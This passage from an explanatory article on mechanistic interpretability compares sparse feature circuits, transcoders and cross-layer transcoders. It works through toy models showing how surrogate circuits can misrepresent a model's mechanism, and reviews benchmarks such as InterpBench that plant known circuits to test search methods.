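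Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, including sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They used Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma 2 2B, for which suitable SAEs already existed. Feature circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma preserved more than half of the behaviour. Circuits made of neurons needed roughly 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to preserve half. Removing only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the behaviour, even with all the error nodes still in place, while eliminating it through neurons required removing hundreds or thousands of them.

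The gap between features and neurons is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The neurons included coordinates after the down-projection, which make poor nodes. An error node also counts as one node although it carries an entire vector. Marks and colleagues recognised that this made the comparison unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP layers did moderate damage. Removing those of the residual stream as well severely disrupted the model and lowered the best faithfulness score a circuit could reach, because anything a residual-stream SAE misses is then lost to everything downstream. A good part of the behaviour therefore passed through error nodes, which nobody could interpret.

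The circuits that Marks and colleagues actually interpreted were less faithful than the ones behind these results. They include the 86-node circuit described earlier, which came from Pythia and handles agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". Its counterpart in Gemma had 223 nodes, and both circuits scored 0.21 even with their error nodes included. This seems hard to square with 100 nodes preserving half of the behaviour in Pythia. Part of the explanation may be that the larger test averaged over all four kinds of sentence and scored only the later two thirds of each circuit. (Early features often respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the ones used to find the circuits.)

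In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared more than 85 per cent of their features, which suggests that the models process the two constructions similarly. This is a plausible account of how a model might handle agreement, but by this measure it covers about a fifth of the behaviour. The more faithful circuits were too big to label by hand.

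### Getting past the MLP

In a sparse feature circuit, the model's own MLP still runs between one feature and the next. This keeps the calculation true to the model but makes it hard to state a general rule about how two features interact. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues write the effect of an earlier feature $z$ on a later one $z'$, through an MLP with output $y$, as

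$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on which of the layer's neurons are active, and therefore on the rest of the prompt. For example, suppose $z$ affects $z'$ through a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - u)$, where $u$ comes from some other feature. If $z = 2$ and $u = 0$, the slope is 1 and $z$ gets a score of 2. If $u = 3$ with $z$ still at 2, the neuron is off, the slope is 0, and $z$ gets a score of 0. A real SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own threshold. One can still calculate a score for any single prompt, but it doesn't carry over to other prompts. Averaging over many prompts gives a general score that may be wrong for each of them.

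A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the layer. It has nearly the same form as an SAE:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The important change is in the target. Here $x$ is the MLP's input, and the transcoder has to match the MLP's output:

$$L = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$$

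To compare readability, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, both trained on one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. The difference is too small to show that either is more readable, but it suggests that switching to transcoders loses little readability.

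The benefit comes when one feature feeds another. An active feature $i$ in layer $l$ adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. A feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$ takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own encoder vector. Ignoring normalisation, the direct contribution of the first to the second at the same token is therefore

$$\underbrace{z^{(l,i)}(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \; \underbrace{\left(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\right)}_{\text{does not}}$$

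If the decoder vector is $(0.5, 1)$ and the encoder vector is $(2, -0.5)$, their dot product is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. This weight is the same for every prompt, so an activation of 3 on one prompt contributes 1.5 and an activation of 1 on another contributes 0.5. The nonlinearity is now inside the features, and the step from one feature to the next is linear until the later feature applies its own ReLU.

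Researchers can use the constant part to learn about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small by the embedding of every vocabulary token. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko", so the feature probably detects Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

The weights are less informative between features deep inside a large model. Millions of features share the residual stream, and two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no obvious relation to games. The list became much clearer when they multiplied each weight $V_{st}$, from source $s$ to target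 $t$, by the source's average activation at the times when the target is active:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

With this correction, a pair of features that is never active together scores zero. But the score now depends on data, and the original quantity was appealing because it needed none. Ameisen and colleagues found that the corrected score was also high for some connections with tiny weights. It is poor at capturing inhibition too, because a feature that reliably switches another one off will rarely be active at the same time.

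Information also travels between tokens, through attention heads. For a head that attends from token $t$ to an earlier token $s$ with weight $\alpha_{ts}$, Dunefsky and colleagues calculate the contribution to a later feature as

$$\alpha_{ts}\left(f_{\text{enc}} \cdot W_{OV}\,x_s\right)$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at the earlier token and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. This treats the attention weight as given. To find a circuit, they start from one feature, keep its largest contributors, look for the largest contributors to those, and continue backwards, discarding the weaker paths as they go.

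### Features that write to many layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears in several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders to trace an analogy about capital cities, they found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. Such a path is tedious to read, and if a transcoder misses one of the features, the researcher cannot trace the path any further back.

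Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives each feature one encoder and several decoders. The feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\right) \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the prediction of that layer's MLP output $y^\ell$. All the layers train together on

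$$L = \sum_\ell \left\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1. The penalty for a strongly active feature is therefore only slightly larger than for a moderately active one, so the total penalty is closer to a count of the active features, which researchers want to keep small.

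The penalty uses the norm of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes to one layer with a vector of length 1 has a norm of 1, and a feature that writes to four layers with vectors of length 1 has a norm of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a combined norm of 4. The penalty therefore favors merging a repeated feature into a single one, as intended, but it favors merging just as much when the layers are doing different things. On small models with a known mechanism, this can lead a CLT to skip real steps.

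In the Copenhagen example, the CLT reduced the whole chain to features in the first layer. The average path from input to output in its graph had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. But the per-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in turn, which the CLT's graph did not show at all. If the model does work that way, the CLT's shorter explanation is less accurate.

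Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on each token on average, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

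The replacement model substitutes the CLT's predictions for every MLP output in the original model. For the research model, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or was more than 80 per cent confident about, so it left out many of the easiest cases. Small errors accumulate because they distort the inputs to later layers, and the CLT was not trained on such distorted inputs.

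### Building a graph for one prompt

The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation divisors and the CLT's error at every layer and token position. They then run the replacement model with those patterns and divisors fixed, adding each error back at the layer and position where it arose. Every activation now matches the original exactly, and the only nonlinear functions left are those inside the features.

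The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ describes how a change at one layer reaches a later one through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The formula is the same product that Dunefsky and colleagues use, summed over all the layers the source writes to. But $J$ contains the attention patterns, so the weight is constant only for the part that stays at the same token. The edges into a feature add up to its value before JumpReLU, so the graph accounts for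 all of each feature's input, including any part that comes from errors.

An error node has edges going out but none coming in, so a path that reaches one stops there. This is often tolerable, but Ameisen and colleagues show a case where it ruins the explanation. Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal to anything in the request. The CLT had probably been trained on very little text like this. The limitation is serious because unusual inputs are often the ones people most want explained.

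Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

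The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and 99.8 per cent of the edges. They say they chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable. Because the influence calculation ignores signs, it counts two strong paths as important even if they cancel each other out.

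The last step is to group the remaining nodes, which may still number in the hundreds. For example, the research model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features for different spellings and contexts are active on "Digital", but only the word's first letter matters here, so Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one "supernode". The simplified diagram shows each of the last three words activating features for its first letter, which promote "DAG".

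Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The features are often narrower than the concepts in the explanation. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a person has to group the features that promote that word. Some groups also contain features with other meanings, such as one in a group for Michael Jordan that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

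This gives the researcher a lot of freedom, and no score for the finished diagram limits that freedom. Ameisen and colleagues score the full and pruned graphs, but they choose not to measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because these leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. Marks and colleagues did report such a figure, 0.21, for their interpreted circuits. To judge a diagram of supernodes, the reader has to rely on the experiments in which the researchers suppress a supernode and see what changes.

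The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the label on the correct option but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call graphs like these essentially useless, and note that older methods could explain the first case.

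Inactive features are also missing, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for a known person suppress other features that would lead the model to say it can't answer. Understanding why the model made up an answer about someone requires knowing why those other features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but this requires some idea of what to look for.

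### A perfect match that proves little

The local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly, which can sound like strong evidence that it works the same way. A small example shows why it isn't. Suppose an MLP layer has two inputs and computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_1, x_2) = \left(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\right)$$

On a prompt where both inputs are 1, the MLP outputs $(2.0, 1.0)$ and a transcoder outputs $(1.8, 0.7)$. The error node carries the difference, $(0.2, 0.3)$, so adding it back recovers the MLP's output exactly. This would work for any transcoder, even one that always output $(0, 0)$, because its error node would carry the full $(2.0, 1.0)$.

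A small error isn't enough either. Two very different transcoders could both give $(1.8, 0.7)$ here:

- Transcoder A has two features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which write $(1.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0.7)$. It follows the layer's own method, with slightly wrong sizes.
- Transcoder B has a single feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which writes $(1.8, 0.7)$. It detects the two inputs occurring together, which the MLP does not do.

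Now change the inputs and leave the error fixed at $(0.2, 0.3)$, as the local replacement model does:

| Inputs | MLP | A plus fixed error | B plus fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(2.0, 1.0)$ | $(2.0, 1.0)$ | $(2.0, 1.0)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(2.0, 0.0)$ | $(2.0, 0.3)$ | $(0.2, 0.3)$ |
| $(2, 1)$ | $(4.0, 1.0)$ | $(3.8, 1.0)$ | $(3.8, 1.7)$ |

When the second input disappears, the MLP's first output doesn't change. With transcoder A, the only mistake is a leftover 0.3 from an error that no longer applies. With transcoder B, the first output falls from 2.0 to 0.2. An attribution graph built on B would falsely show the second input as a cause of the first output. It would also look simpler than A's graph because it has one feature instead of two.

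Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They liken the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate further away. This slightly overstates the local model's accuracy, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the slope at that point, while adding back a constant corrects only the value. For example, even a tiny change to $x_2$ affects transcoder B's first output but not the MLP's. Testing the mechanism therefore requires perturbing something. When Ameisen and colleagues did this on real models, the local replacement model predicted the effects reasonably well one layer later and much less well in layers beyond that.

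An SAE could not have made transcoder B's mistake, because it models what a layer's output contains, not how the layer produced it. If the two outputs of this layer usually rise together, an SAE might represent them with one feature in the direction $(2, 1)$, which would accurately describe the output on this prompt. Olah describes the arrival of transcoders in 2024 as a change from modelling representation to modelling computation, and says he underestimated how radical it was. He particularly worries that a transcoder with readable features and a low error on ordinary text may still generalise differently from the model to other inputs.

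## Tests on small models whose mechanism is known

Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a circuit traced through a replacement model explains the original only if both models work the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares this reliance on a surrogate to the use of model organisms in biology, where researchers study a convenient species and assume, often without testing, that their conclusions apply to another.

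Interventions reduce the problem if researchers measure the result in the original model. In one paper, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced a transcoder feature for Texas with one for California. The original model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the researchers could manipulate only the features that the transcoder had learned, so the paper concludes that such tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

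Nobody knows the mechanism of a language model well enough to check an explanation against it, so researchers test explanations on small models whose mechanism they chose themselves.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's toy model is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Olah found that a transcoder trained on this layer learns almost exactly the two features per input expected from the formula.

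Olah then made one input much more common. The vector $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ now made up 5 per cent of the training data. The layer itself did not change and still treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned an extra feature:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature has an activation of 1 on $p$, where the dot product is 3, and writes $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$, the correct output. On $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ the dot product is 1 and the feature stays off. The transcoder can now handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three, which lowers its sparsity penalty. The three ordinary features also shift so that they are inactive on $p$. For example, a feature that read $x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3$ would get 0 on $p$ but would still be correct whenever $x_1$ was the only nonzero input of the three.

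A transcoder can memorise an input that the model didn't, but only if the data repeat that input and the training penalises active features. Olah varied the repetition and the penalty and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. A feature for a single input can be faithful, because language models probably memorise some texts. But web text also contains many repeated passages, so someone who finds a transcoder feature for a famous speech can't tell from the feature alone whether the model memorised the speech or only the transcoder did.

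### Matching the Jacobian

At $p$, the layer and the transcoder give the same output for different reasons, and their derivatives reveal this. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If only the memorised feature is active, the Jacobians for the first three coordinates at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

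In the real layer, a small increase in $x_1$ raises only $y_1$. In the transcoder it raises all three outputs.

Olah's remedy is to penalize the difference between the two matrices by adding $\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$, the sum of its squared entries, to the training loss. Six entries differ by 1 here, so the penalty is 6.

Computing a full Jacobian for every token would be very expensive in a real model. A residual stream 4,000 numbers wide gives a matrix with 16 million entries. But multiplying a Jacobian by a single vector is cheap, and the same penalty can be written as an average over random vectors $v$:

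$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$$

This holds exactly if each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it holds up to a constant factor for some other distributions. In the example, $v = (1, 1, 1)$ gives 12 and $v = (1, -1, 1)$ gives 4. Of the eight possible vectors, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is $48/8 = 6$.

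With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder, although the ordinary features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder could also lower the penalty without learning the right mechanism. Suppose it adds a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x_2 - 99.9)$ and writes −0.01 times its activation to $y_1$. At $p$ the activation is 0.1, so $y_1$ changes by only −0.001, but its derivative with respect to $x_2$ changes by $-0.01 \times 100 = -1$, which cancels one of the six wrong entries. Features like this have large weights and very negative biases, so they are barely active and add little to a penalty on total activation. Olah reports that using the tanh penalty instead helps significantly.

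A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model stores concepts in superposition, one concept might be spread over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts. When that concept is active, the Jacobian has one strong direction for it and nine weak ones that belong to the others. Olah considers these weak directions a by-product of superposition and thinks a transcoder should leave them out. This makes the penalty hard to tune, since a mismatch can come from either a wrong mechanism or a sensible simplification. Olah presents this work as preliminary and deserving of low confidence, but it gave later researchers a quantity to measure in transcoders for real language models.

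### Two steps that become one

Olah's example concerns one layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a two-layer model to show how a CLT can remove a whole step. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

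$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1) \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer has one:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, the first layer gives $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The second layer gives $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, so the expression is true. If $c$ changes to 1, it equals $d$, so $h$ and $i$ both fall to 0.

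The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Both reconstructed the model perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the expression was true. It could have read the original inputs instead, since they were still in the residual stream at that point.

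The CLT never activated a feature in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each detected a case where one of the XORs was false and turned off the corresponding intermediate values. A simplified version of a feature for the combination above is

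$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$$

which is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other 15. A circuit traced through such features runs straight from the inputs to $i$. It shows $e$ and $h$ as side effects, although the real model cannot compute $i$ without them.

The penalty encourages this because, as described earlier, it favors merged features. The CLT needs active features in the first layer anyway, to reconstruct that layer's output. Suppose such a feature has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1. With the constant $c$ in the tanh penalty set to 1, its penalty is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. Adding a second decoder vector of length 1 raises the combined length to $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty to $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$, an increase of 0.13. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.76. Some CLTs keep only a fixed number of the most active features and don't penalize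 decoder length, so for them the extra vector adds no penalty.

The researchers suggest penalising the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs about the same penalty as $N$ features, but they had not tested this. Someone who had tried it on CLTs for the Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

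In the online discussion, the commenter who cared only about wrong predictions on unusual inputs suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Another commenter thought it was possible to build a one-layer CLT for this task that was correct on every input, and asked whether its circuit would then matter. The researchers liked the proposed test but replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original model solves the task. Even a CLT with perfect reconstruction on every input, they said, would still hide that the model uses two steps.

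The simplified lookup features can be tested on other values, such as $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$. In the real model, $e = 2$ and the other three neurons are 0, so $i = 1$, but all four lookup features give 0. The real model and the lookup table also respond differently to an intervention on ordinary inputs. If $e$ is erased after the first layer in the earlier example, the real model's $i$ falls from 1 to 0, but the lookup table's $i$ stays at 1. The disagreement over definitions therefore matters less here than it seems, because even someone who cares only about predictions would have reason to reject this CLT.

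### Signs of the same effect in language models

A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may be impossible for a task with many more. To see whether the incentive matters in practice, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active on average. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. The researchers also trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, on a summed loss, so joint training alone does not explain the difference.

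They also traced several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, including memorised texts, invented prompts and sentences from the internet. All layers contributed about equally to the most likely next token when traced with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all the contribution came from features in the first two layers when traced with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). This comparison is less controlled because the two sets of transcoders came from different projects. For one memorised passage, from a software licence, the two kinds of transcoder supported different accounts of how the model recalls the text.

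These results fit the theory but don't confirm it. Researchers designed CLTs to replace a feature that recurs in many layers with a single early one, so even a perfectly faithful CLT should shift some activity towards the early layers. The researchers acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look the same as a shortcut past the layers in between. To distinguish the two, they propose blocking what one layer passes to the next for that feature. The behaviour should survive if the layers are only reinforcing the same feature, but break if the later layer needs an intermediate result.

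### Many circuits in one small network

In-model circuits have a different weakness because many of them may fit the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. Their first example network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every subgraph as its own network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

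They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, which added a second source of ambiguity. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a + 0.5b)$, with inputs of 0 or 1. Its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if everything above 0.25 counts as "true", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.75. Both interpretations are acceptable as long as the neurons that follow also have a consistent interpretation. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

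Testing explanations by intervention can still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and these have different intermediate steps. To test a match between an algorithm and the network, the researchers gave one step of the algorithm the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding swap in the network, and checked that the outputs agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

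As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These are minimum counts, because the larger searches left out circuits that used more than 70 per cent of the network.

These totals may overstate the problem because they count every subgraph that works, so two "different" circuits may differ by a single unimportant connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the data rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained the same network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. Language models have to do far more with their neurons, which could reduce the ambiguity further. However, a larger network trained to distinguish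 handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Choosing the smallest circuit didn't solve the problem in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a very different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those outside the circuit, or to pass several kinds of test. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions. Having several working explanations may be fine for someone who wants to predict or control a model, but not for someone who wants to know which intermediate steps it uses.

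### Planting a circuit and looking for it

Another way to test search algorithms is to plant a circuit in a transformer and see whether they find it. The tool Tracr translates short programs directly into transformer weights, but most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used such programs to train more realistic transformers. Their 86 small models perform tasks such as reversing a sequence, and one performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task.

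For each model, Gupta and colleagues decided in advance which heads and MLP layers should carry out each step of the program. During training they repeatedly swapped in the value of one step from another input, in both the program and the transformer, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. This trained the chosen components to carry out their steps, but components outside this planted circuit could still affect the output, and did. The researchers therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped the value of a component outside the circuit.

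They then ran several search algorithms on 16 of the models and scored each algorithm by how reliably it ranked edges in the planted circuit above other edges, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, scored significantly higher than edge attribution patching (EAP). A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen EAP score about 91 per cent of the time. EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several blends of the two inputs, did not differ significantly from ACDC.

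This reverses the earlier result of Syed and colleagues, who used circuits found by hand as the standard. Planted circuits are a firmer standard, but Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfect accuracy. Such small gradients would put EAP at a particular disadvantage.

How well a planted circuit accounts for a model's output also depends on the type of ablation, and a type that suits one kind of toy model can fail on another. When Gupta and colleagues swapped activations between inputs or used averages, components outside the circuit had almost no effect. When they set activations to zero, some of those components mattered a great deal. In one model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output on three quarters of inputs. Training had only made the model insensitive to swaps, so components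 outside the circuit could still make a constant contribution, which zeroing would remove. By contrast, Conmy and colleagues had found that ACDC worked perfectly with zeros on Tracr's own models, probably because zero is a normal value for most activations there.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also include a model with a planted indirect-object circuit in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods. They point out that nobody knows the best score a circuit could achieve in an ordinary model, but when the circuit is known, researchers can count the edges a method correctly finds and those it misses.

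More recent results suggest that matching the model's behaviour is a poor substitute for that count. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four search algorithms on ten InterpBench models and kept only circuits with as many edges as the planted one. They replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from other prompts and measured how often it still gave the same answer as the intact model. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

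| Task | Planted circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale a sequence by its largest element | 100.0% | 25.8% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Reverse a sequence | 97.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Return the last element | 97.3% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Double the first half of a sequence | 98.2% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 97.8% |

EAP failed badly on the first task and on one other, but came close to the planted circuit on the remaining eight. EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's answers more often than the planted circuit did on nine of the ten tasks, and equally often on the tenth. At least some of them must therefore have differed from the planted circuit, but a researcher who didn't know the true mechanism would have had good reason to prefer them.

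Geng and colleagues also checked whether a common faithfulness measure, the KL divergence from the intact model's output, identifies the more accurate of two circuits of equal size. Among circuits that the algorithms found in the InterpBench models, the measure ranked the less accurate one higher in 8.7 per cent of pairs when they used activations from other prompts, and in 28.9 per cent when they used zeros. In ordinary language models the figures were 18.0 and 41.2 per cent. With activations from other prompts, most of the mistakes in the InterpBench models were between circuits whose accuracy differed by well under one percentage point. With zeros the differences could be much larger, and on one task the circuits that scored better than the planted one were less accurate than it by an average of 61 points.

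The two measures should disagree somewhat, because one compares whole probability distributions and the other only the top answer. Geng and colleagues argue that the ablation itself also contributes, since it gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. They took 100 cases in which the measure had clearly ranked the worse circuit first and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which made success easier, but a very small restoration was often enough.

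### From small models to large ones

Experiments on toy models can prove that a failure is possible and show what causes it, but not how often it happens in a language model. The CLT's lookup table had to cover only 16 inputs, and Olah chose data that would encourage memorisation. But the loss functions that encourage both failures are also used on real models, so the failures may well persist at scale.

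Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails to find the circuit in a tiny model will also fail in a large one. EAP's failure in their tests is a reason for caution about this argument, since it may be partly due to the planted models' unusual gradients. Success on a toy model is even weaker evidence about large models, because each InterpBench model performs a single task and has few features that could interfere with a search algorithm. For the same reason, Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on InterpBench. The evidence against surrogates therefore comes from different toy models than the evidence against in-model circuits, so comparing the two can't show which approach is more reliable.

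Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models should show why it would. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the ambiguity persists in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches on a copying task returned circuits with different edges, but these circuits worked about equally well on one another's inputs, which suggests that they were partial views of one computation rather than different mechanisms.

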